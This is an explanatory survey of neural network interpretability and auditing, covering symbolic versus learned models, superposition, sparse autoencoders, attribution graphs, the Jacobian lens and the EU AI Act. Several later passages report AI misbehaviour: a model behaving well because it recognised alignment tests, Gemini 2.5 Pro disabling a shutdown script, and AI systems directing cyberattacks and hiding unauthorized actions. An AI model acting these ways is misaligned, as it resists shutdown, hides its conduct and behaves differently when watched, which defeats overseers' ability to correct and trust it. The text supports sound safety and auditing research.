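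Lipton gives an example of a linear model in which an input is correctly labelled but its weight can still mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on "vaccinated" might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Presumably this is because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, so a model without those inputs may associate the vaccine with the illness. The weight has no meaning apart from the other inputs. Linear models also tend to need heavily processed inputs to compete with deep networks, which can work on nearly raw data. Lipton therefore thinks that choosing between them often means trading decomposability against algorithmic transparency.

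Any kind of model can become too large to simulate. Lipton accepts that "a reasonable time" for working through a model is vague, but human capacity is limited enough that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A single decision can still be easy to trace, as with Rudin's long rule lists. A tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have over a million leaves, but a person can follow any one case through it in a minute.

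Two commenters under Wentworth's post disagreed about how useful it is to be able to trace a model's decisions. A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, cited work that approximates trained models with decision trees. Another commenter replied that if the language model GPT-3 were approximated this way, one could trace any decision through the tree but would struggle to predict what it would do in a new situation without running it. The researcher thought that being able to trace decisions was already a victory over neural networks. That may well be true for a rejected loan applicant, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the system needs to know about cases that haven't come up yet.

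For relu networks the conversion can be exact. A commenter on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) observed that any such network can be turned into a decision tree, though perhaps an extremely large one. For the two-weight model, the tree only has to test whether x is positive. In a larger network, each relu neuron is either on or off, and once a reader knows which are on, the rest is a linear formula. A tree can therefore test the neurons one after another. With ten neurons it has up to 1,024 leaves, and with 300 it has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of these leaves may be impossible to reach, but the result is a fully symbolic model that nobody could read.

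### Whether learning is to blame

Alex Khripin objected to Wentworth's view that people who build a causal diagram by hand already know what its nodes mean. For example, "season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Wentworth answered that the variables in large hand-written programs also drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. He conceded that the problem is much worse in a learned system than in a hand-written one of the same size.

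Another commenter argued that the important word in "deep learning" is "learning", because people could read a neural network if engineers chose a meaning for every neuron in advance and set the weights to match. Small Bayesian networks are likewise readable because somebody wrote them. A further commenter emphasized whether people train each component to do a job they have defined or train everything together end to end. On either account, the contrast that Wentworth attacks is largely between written and learned models, and whether the model is neural matters less.

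Wentworth replied that logical and probabilistic models could in principle solve any problem that deep learning can, but not if a person has to write the whole structure by hand. He argued that a large neural network should therefore be compared with a large Bayesian network learned from data, whose nodes would also lack names. His position depends less on the labels than on the premise that nobody can write out by hand what the best systems need to know. People who would use readable models for parole and credit decisions can accept this premise, because a few rules may be enough for those decisions.

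Khripin and Wentworth disagree partly about what "interpretable" means. Khripin imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It would fail in a deciduous forest in winter, but anyone who read the code could predict that, so Khripin called it interpretable. Wentworth called it uninterpretable because what it detects isn't trees. Khripin's sense is more useful to an engineer who wants to know when a system will break. Khripin had also trained models to approximate a physical system, and found that linear and other simple models had an advantage unrelated to labels. He could trivially guarantee that they would behave smoothly in regions where he had no data, whereas doing so for a complex neural network took considerable effort.

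### Fewer parts and a known procedure

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with most of the argument but thought the post's title was too strong. If a probabilistic program needs 5 unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and deep learning needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If the program needs a trillion and deep learning needs a quadrillion, the program may still be easier to interpret in some literal sense, but people can't read either one. Byrnes expects systems with general intelligence to be more like the trillion-parameter case, and suggested the title should have said that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

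A respondent to Byrnes questioned whether M would usually be much smaller. The respondent expected flexible probabilistic models to need about as many parameters as neural networks, except where people understand the process well enough to constrain the model, as in physics, or where the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to find. Rearrest data are probably that noisy, which would help explain why Rudin's short lists look so good at predicting rearrest. It would also mean that their success is weak evidence about tasks such as recognising speech or writing software.

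Even if the problem of reference were completely solved and every label were correct, a model could still be too large to read. A reply to Khripin imagined converting a neural network into a Bayesian network with a billion nodes, each with an accurate description a few paragraphs long. Reading the descriptions at one a minute would take about 1,900 years. The commenter guessed that if people needed a thousand more units of understanding to trust such a system with critical decisions, the conversion would supply between one and five.

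A different reply concerns how the nodes are used. Software that runs a Bayesian network applies a known inference algorithm, which combines the network's stored probabilities to calculate the probability of whatever the user asks about. A commenter argued that this structure leaves less room for dangerous computations and gives an inspector less to check. Wentworth partly agreed. He wrote that it would be great progress to discover that a neural network was doing Bayesian inference on some huge internal diagram, even if the diagram remained obscure, and that with a Bayesian network people already know this is happening.

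A Bayesian network can contain an entire neural network, because a node can give probability one to the result of any fixed calculation on its inputs, such as a relu. An inspector of such a network would have a guarantee that the software performs inference correctly, but would know very little else. The restriction is useful only if the designers also limit what the nodes can compute.

### Large models that people wrote

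Another commenter, gwern, proposed as a general law that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. xuan objected with three large symbolic models: the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. No single person fully understands any of them, but people build, use and improve them. Byrnes agreed that gwern's law was an exaggeration and preferred to say that a model simple enough to interpret is too simple for general intelligence.

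These examples show that size alone doesn't make a model useless to its readers. A programmer who wants to change how Unity handles collisions can find the relevant part and mostly ignore the rest. The philosophers Erasmus and Brunet similarly argue that adding complexity to an explanation of a phenomenon doesn't make the phenomenon less explainable. They would rather ask in what sense AI systems are explainable than whether they are. An explanation too long for one person to follow could still be correct, and a team could divide it up if people can understand its parts separately. Programmers deliberately build software from such parts, but end-to-end training doesn't specifically reward a model for having them.

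But people wrote all three of xuan's examples, and xuan acknowledged that program synthesis was still in its infancy. The hope is that learning procedures can produce programs with the same virtues. One system xuan described searches among time-series descriptions that its designers composed from meaningful elements, so a reader can check whether the result includes a trend or a repeating cycle. Language models might then supply informative names for the variables. Byrnes was happy to believe this of a small model of handwritten characters, but not of a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. He asked who would find English labels for the intuitions a great physicist uses when thinking about mathematics. Language models have become much better at programming since that 2022 exchange, which helps with naming variables in code, but Byrnes was asking about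 ideas that may have no names.

*Insofar as You've Missed Reality's Ontology* considers two ways to push a neural network towards readability during training. Designers can reward sparsity, meaning that most of the network's internal numbers are zero, or search over symbolic programs. According to the post, weak pressure leaves the network about as messy as before, while strong pressure severely damages its performance. The post estimates that useful sparsity makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. Though pessimistic, it treats readability as a matter of degree, since careful tuning might still find a usable compromise.

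In a later discussion of neurosymbolic systems, Wentworth supported building readable logic on top of neural networks. But he thought designers would first have to find which structures inside the network the symbols should connect to, because training alone can't rule out failures such as reasoning shortcuts. His opponent answered that better training methods and empirical tests could also justify confidence in the symbols, and that reverse engineering a network might be no easier than engineering a better one.

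## The view that trained networks can be reverse-engineered

Researchers can test how hard it is to reverse engineer a network by attempting it, as Chris Olah began doing in 2018. Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this work. He and the researchers who followed him think gradient descent leaves recognisable parts in a network, even though nobody designed or named them. They think people can find these parts, work out what they respond to and check the answer by experiment. They accept Wentworth's point that neurons come without labels, and see working out what the neurons do as their job.

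### Curve detectors

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues make three claims, which they call speculative. The first is that the basic units of a network are features, each of which corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which carry out identifiable pieces of computation. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

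Their most thorough example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its early layers contains a family of neurons that seem to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Photographs that strongly excite one of these neurons contain curves at that neuron's orientation. Artificial curves excite it too, but straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond.

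The weights fit this account. Each curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, with these weights arranged along the shape of the curve, so a short matching piece anywhere on it raises the response. Its weights from simpler detectors for the opposite orientation are negative. The account was precise enough for the researchers to set the weights of new neurons by hand, and these neurons behaved much like the trained ones. The researchers still can't rule out that some other, rare pattern excites the neurons, and they don't understand the role of many small weights.

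Some features had no existing name. A group of neurons in the same network responds to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The team had not expected this feature but found it simple once they understood it. The example goes a small way toward answering Byrnes's question about ideas that may have no names.

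The claim that different networks learn similar features has the least support. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several image classifiers but call this evidence anecdotal. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, think that efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed if the claim were false. Olah and colleagues think that researchers could still study the few models that matter most to society, but would have to start again with each new one.

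### Three features in two neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron that responds to five things feeds into another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them matter.

Olah and colleagues traced how some neurons come to respond to both cars and dogs. A neuron in a middle layer of the network detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron, and the weights instead spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

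A layer with two neurons can show how this might work. Each activation of the layer is a point in a plane, with one coordinate per neuron. Suppose the network has to store three features and gives them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When a feature is on, the network adds its direction to the activation. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results.

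| Features on | Activation | Readouts | Readouts after relu |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature on, the other two readouts should be zero but come out at −0.5. A relu removes this interference. With two features on, only the right pair is positive after the relu, but at half strength. With all three on, the activation is the same as with none, so the information is lost. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features rarely occur together, as cars and dogs rarely do in the same part of a photograph.

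The second neuron in this example goes up for the second feature and down for the third, so anyone who studied it alone would find it confusing, although each feature has a definite direction. Larger layers can hold far more features with less interference, because an n-dimensional space can fit only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Superposition is still a hypothesis about real networks, and Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's co-authors, has since challenged it.

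### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features share neurons, an analyst needs some way to recover the directions without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to do this. It takes an activation x from the original network and computes a much longer list of feature strengths f, from which it rebuilds x:

- f = relu(W_enc·x + b)
- x̂ = W_dec·f
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of f)

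Gradient descent sets the two tables of weights, W_enc and W_dec, and the constants b. The first part of the loss penalises bad reconstructions. The second part, scaled by λ, penalises feature activity so that only a few features are on at a time. Without the second part, there would be countless ways to split an activation among so many features.

For the two-neuron layer, an autoencoder could use the three directions as both its encoder and its decoder weights. If only the first feature is on, f is (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. If the first two are on, f is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the reconstruction has the right direction but half the length, giving a squared error of 0.25. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. Training doesn't name the features,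 so people still have to look at the texts that activate each one and decide what those texts have in common.

A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point but not how the network computes the next one. A transcoder is a similar network trained to predict the output of a block of neurons from its input, so it can replace the block. In a language model, each layer normally has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes the information at each position. Both read from the residual stream, a list of numbers kept for each position, and add their results to it.

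Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, with residual stream x^ℓ and true MLP output y^ℓ, it computes

- features: a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ·x^ℓ)
- predicted output: ŷ^ℓ = the sum of W_dec^(k→ℓ)·a^k over all layers k up to ℓ

JumpReLU is a ReLU that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. The loss is the sum of the squared errors ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² over the layers, plus a penalty of λ·tanh(c·‖W_dec,i‖·a_i) for each feature i, where c is a constant and ‖W_dec,i‖ is the size of the feature's decoder weights. Tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their strengths.

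The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features, the resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. (They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.)

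Rudin's objection to simplified copies seems to apply here, since a copy whose output differs from the original's half the time is a different model. Two points partly answer the objection. The transcoder has to imitate the activations at every layer, whereas the copies Rudin criticised only had to match the final output. Researchers can also test the replacement model's predictions on the original, and they need to, because even an accurate transcoder may reach its results by a different mechanism.

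### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features affected one another and the output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues construct and check these graphs as follows.

1. They run the original model and record its activations. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, they add the missing amount back as an "error node", which has no interpretation. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values. The corrected replacement model now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
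2. With those values fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of source s to target t is A = a_s·w, where a_s is the activity of the source and w is the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activity. A source with activity 2 and derivative 0.3 contributes 0.6.
3. They remove nodes with little influence on the output. To measure influence, they rescale the contributions into each node so that their sizes sum to one, multiply them along each path and add up the paths. In matrix form this is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.
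4. They label the remaining features and group related ones by hand.
5. They change the activity of a group in the original model and see whether the other groups and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph shows that the model both uses a memorised association between Dallas and Austin and works out that the state is Texas. The association appears as a direct path from Dallas to Austin. In the longer path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate features that promote saying "Austin". Another path runs from "capital" to a group of features that promote naming some capital, and joins the longer path at "Austin".

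The researchers then intervened in the original model. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model produced something that wasn't a capital. In the most informative test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on the shortcut, changing the state should not have changed the answer.

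Arithmetic allows a stricter check, because researchers can plot how a feature responds to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One uses the last digits to determine that the answer ends in 5, others estimate its rough size, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. The account is therefore broadly right but incomplete. The researchers also admit that they mislabelled several of these features when they had only example texts to go by, for instance taking a feature for "6 plus 9" to be one for "the sum ends in 5". Labels for vaguer matters, such as reasons to refuse a request, are presumably even less reliable.

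Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. One reason for the failures is that the method takes attention patterns as given. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't explain the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for making these graphs for models with public weights, so outsiders can test how often the method works for them.

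### Derivatives as measurements

The number w in an attribution graph is a derivative that software computes by backpropagation. The differentiability that lets gradient descent train a network therefore also helps people explain it, because the same backward pass measures how sensitive an output is to every internal quantity. A large decision tree is not differentiable, so people have no comparable way to analyze it.

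Derivatives only describe the effects of small changes. The standard causal test for large changes is activation patching. The analyst runs the model on two inputs, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and recomputes everything after it. The change in the output is the effect of that activation. This takes a separate run for each activation, which requires a lot of compute in a large model.

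Attribution patching approximates activation patching with less computation. It multiplies the difference between an activation's values on two inputs by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every activation in the network.

The two-weight model y = w2·relu(w1·x) shows what can go wrong. Let a = w1·x, with initial weights w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1.5. The input 2 gives a = 1 and an output of 1.5, while the input −2 gives a = −1 and an output of 0. Changing a from 1 to −1 therefore lowers the output by 1.5.

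| Method | Calculation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Set a to −1 and recompute | −1.5 |
| Attribution patching | Slope at a = 1, times the change: 1.5 × (−2) | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope between 1 and −1, times the change: 0.75 × (−2) | −1.5 |

Attribution patching gives twice the true effect because it uses a constant slope of 1.5, but the relu switches off halfway. Deep networks have many such bends in sequence. *RelP* (2025) proposes keeping the multiplication but replacing the raw derivatives with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that uses fixed rules to pass credit for the output backwards through the network. This requires no more computation, and in the paper's experiments the results were closer to those of activation patching.

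Integrated gradients, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, deals with the bends by averaging the slope along the way. Analysts mostly use it to divide the credit for an output F(x) among the inputs. They choose a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, and compute for each input i

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average derivative as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x. The contributions of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), but they depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel is assigned a contribution of zero, even in a picture of a black cat.

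### The Jacobian lens

Patching and integrated gradients explain one output at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, describes a method that averages derivatives over many texts to find which words an activation generally makes a model more likely to produce. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives.

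The method starts from the residual stream h_ℓ at layer ℓ and computes how a small change in it would affect the last layer's residual stream, at the same position and all later ones. It averages these derivatives over positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over positions t, later positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts

To read an activation h_ℓ, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's final step, which normally uses a matrix W_U to turn the last residual stream into token scores. The calculation is softmax(W_U·norm(J_ℓ·h_ℓ)), and the tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

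Averaging the slopes gives only a crude approximation. In the two-weight model, the slope of the output with respect to a is 1.5 when a is positive and 0 otherwise. If a is positive half the time, the average slope is 0.75, and 0.75·a is the wrong output for every value of a except zero. The average slope still correctly shows that raising a tends to raise the output, and the lens needs only this kind of information.

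In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through, the readout showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither number appeared in the text. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the readout showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the soccer component of the activations for a rugby component, the model answered "Rugby".

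They also split the model's representations of concepts into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent. The researchers conclude that these few directions hold what the model can report and reason with, and compare them to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious access in the brain.

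Anthropic invited an outside assessment, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The reviewer reproduced the core results on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and accepts that there is some kind of working memory, but takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain. The review also suggests why derivatives do better than the tuned lens, an earlier method that learns to predict the model's final output from its intermediate activations. The tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer because its predictions include whatever the model usually computes next, whereas a derivative describes a change too small to trigger that further processing. The reviewer expects the derivative-based lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and notes that it shows which concepts are present but not how the model computed them. It is also limited to concepts that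 correspond to a single token, and its readouts in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

The lens may not work on every model. *J-Lens*, a report of a failed replication on the small, older model GPT-2, found that at every layer tested it did worse than the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to intermediate activations. The replication used 30 texts and then 150, far fewer than the original 1,000. But the reviewer found that ten short prompts were enough for good results, so the problem may be GPT-2's size rather than too little data.

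Two later versions improve the readouts. *R-lens* is based on the suspicion that errors build up as derivatives pass backwards through many layers, and it uses the same rules as *RelP*, such as treating normalisation factors as constants. Given "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the new lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, and the original only at layer 14. On nearly all the models tested, removing the new lens's direction for the intermediate concept also damaged the answers more than removing the original's, which suggests that the new direction is closer to the one the model uses. Readouts did not improve on the smallest models.

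Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October. It keeps these rules but changes the averaging. The original lens gives every position in a text equal weight, including those with very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They ask readers to treat the result like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting, but they have released the code and the fitted lenses for others to check.

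## The view that models can be audited without being fully explained

Attribution graphs fail on most prompts, but many questions about a model don't require a complete account of it. A regulator may want to know whether a bank's loan model treats men and women differently, or a safety team may want to know whether a chatbot behaves better when it detects signs of a test. People can check the answers to such questions while most of the network remains unexplained. Even for the two-weight model, the proof that the output is never negative used only the sign of one weight. Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards this view since late 2025.

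### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped pursuing the complete reverse engineering of neural networks. Neel Nanda leads the team and helped found the field. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in 2025, reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

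Much of the disappointment concerned sparse autoencoders. The team spent most of 2024 on them and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given error meant for understanding the model. Larger autoencoders kept finding new concepts in what smaller ones had failed to reconstruct, so the error was not only noise. The researchers learned more from trying to use the features. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

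When researchers disable one component of a network, others may compensate, so the result understates what the component normally does. Researchers also tend to study single predictions, but a model working as an agent uses tools and many rounds of sampled text, which makes its computation much longer. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks combine some legible structure, which drives the main behaviour, with a long tail of messy heuristics. They attribute the field's successes to the legible structure and are willing to ignore the heuristics or just limit the damage these could do.

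The team now starts from a safety goal and picks a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that stands in for the goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic. On Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour at all, because it had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers dealt with this through steering, which works roughly as follows:

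1. They run the model on two prompts, only one of which looks like a test, and record the activations.
2. They subtract one activation from the other. If the activations were (3, 1) for the test and (1, 1) otherwise, the difference would be (2, 0).
3. They subtract this difference from the model's activations while repeating the alignment tests. An activation of (2.5, 4) would become (0.5, 4).

With the adjustment, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions. The subtracted direction might itself include something related to misbehaviour, which could distort the 8 per cent figure. Nanda and colleagues doubt that it did, but they call this an important possibility to check.

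Researchers conducted another investigation without examining the model's internals. While working through maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two incompatible instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This test is stronger evidence for the explanation than the written reasoning, because it doesn't depend on that reasoning being accurate.

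### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components, but over the previous year it shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

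One reason to audit models is that there are now real incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which circumstances influenced it. Another reason is the concern that models increasingly reason without writing it down, so people who read only the text will miss more.

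Nanda and colleagues recommend trying black-box methods first because these have worked surprisingly well, whereas Lindsey wants better white-box monitoring because black-box methods may stop working. Both could be right, since the models changed a good deal in the intervening year. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research itself. They think this approach suits a team that examines new frontier models before almost anyone else, and they recommend more structure for other teams.

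### What a clean result is worth

A tool that can analyze only part of a network can find a problem but can't rule one out. If a harmful goal depended on messy heuristics outside the legible structure, a search of that structure could miss it.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the audit is more likely to catch the problem. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and an audit detects 60 per cent of these and never raises a false alarm. Then 940 models pass, of which 40 have the hidden goal, so the chance that a passing model has one is about 4 per cent. If the audit detected 95 per cent, the chance would be about 0.6 per cent. A second audit that also detects 60 per cent would reduce the 4 per cent to under 2 if its failures were unrelated to the first audit's, but it would help little if both audits overlooked the same heuristics.

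The detection rate is difficult to measure. Researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether a separate team finds it, but a goal that arose by accident might be harder to find. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only detects explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They recommend regularly looking for ways in which a proxy task could mislead. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a generally favourable review, objects that they never explain how a researcher would notice that a task no longer measured progress toward the real goal, or who should check. The more hostile *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability methods have to beat less resource-intensive black-box methods on a metric, only research that improves the metric survives, even if it explains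 nothing.

Nanda's team largely concedes that its tools can't prove a model safe. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, his interview with Wiblin, Nanda says he sees no realistic way to understand a model's complexities well enough to give "robust guarantees". He and his colleagues answer "Maybe?" to the question of whether they are just giving up. They explain that they have given up on complete reverse engineering, but not on making advanced AI go well, which they think doesn't require it. They don't rule out that the ambitious approach could succeed, and they want some researchers to continue with it. Lindsey's reasons suggest a further answer, that models already misbehave in ways somebody has to investigate with whatever tools exist.

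A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that large parts of the safety field no longer try to solve misalignment, and that great discoveries rarely come from people who demand results within ten years. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress is incremental and that incremental work can greatly reduce risk. The disagreement depends partly on how much harm a missed problem would do. A 4 per cent chance of a hidden fault may be tolerable in a loan model, whose mistakes a bank can correct, but not in a system that could do irreversible harm.

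### What an auditor can examine

Suppose a bank buys a neural network that scores loan applicants. The seller claims that the training data left out ethnicity, that an applicant's sex never affects the decision, that the network doesn't infer ethnicity from other information, and that the network now in use is the one that passed the last audit. An auditor would need different evidence for each claim.

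The auditor can examine the model's development by reading the training code, inspecting the data and reviewing the seller's own test results. This would establish whether someone removed the ethnicity column, and might also reveal that the data still included postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. But records can't show that a required step produced the correct result, as with the misclassified fault in the drug-manufacturing design of Rombach and colleagues.

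An auditor can test the behaviour of a bank's model by submitting 3,000 typical applications twice, changing only the applicant's sex. If no decision changes, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that sex affects fewer than one in a thousand such decisions, because at a rate of one in a thousand the chance of seeing no change in 3,000 pairs is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Sex could still affect nearly 1,000 decisions in a million, and the result doesn't cover applications unlike those in the sample.

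The auditor can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict ethnicity from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about ethnicity, but the network may not use it. To find out, the auditor would have to remove the relevant direction from the activations and see whether the scores change.

These findings apply only to the model the auditor examined. An auditor with access to the bank's computers can compare the stored weights with the approved ones, but proving to an outsider which model produced a given decision is technically harder.

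### The argument over access

An auditor who can only submit applications and read the scores could properly test only the second of the seller's claims. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such access is too little. They want auditors to have white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, meaning information about training and deployment, such as code, data, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

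They argue that purely black-box audits are inadequate, first because a limited number of queries reveals little about inputs nobody tried. Black-box auditors also can't study a system's components separately. If a chatbot refuses to give instructions for making a weapon, they may not know whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked its answer, which would matter a great deal if someone stole the weights and ran the model without the filter. Explanations based only on outputs are often unreliable, as Rudin's example of COMPAS and race illustrates. When a black-box audit does find a fault, it gives the developer little help in fixing it.

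White-box access lets an auditor search for faults much more efficiently. Backpropagation can compute how each part of an input affects a harmful output, so the auditor can adjust the whole input to make that output more likely, instead of guessing which changes to try. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether it regains abilities that safety training appeared to remove.

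Developers have reason to worry that auditors could leak weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box tools through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, or work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditors had, because readers otherwise can't judge how much to trust a clean result.

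Apollo Research, a safety organisation where three of the paper's authors worked, wants evaluators to establish both that a model shows a behaviour and why. The Sonnet 4.5 case supports this, since the behavioural tests alone suggested that the model was perfectly aligned. The Gemini case seems to count against it, and Nanda and colleagues write that they no longer believe white-box methods are inherently more rigorous. But they were choosing among methods with full access to their company's models. Their experience is a good reason to try simple methods first, but it does little to justify denying outside auditors the use of white-box methods.

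### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those listed in its Annex III, such as systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the Act takes full effect that year. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and thinks they mainly bought time.

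| Duty | Applies from | Does it require an account of internals? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: automatic logs | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | No |
| AI Act, Article 13: information for deployers | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | Not in general |
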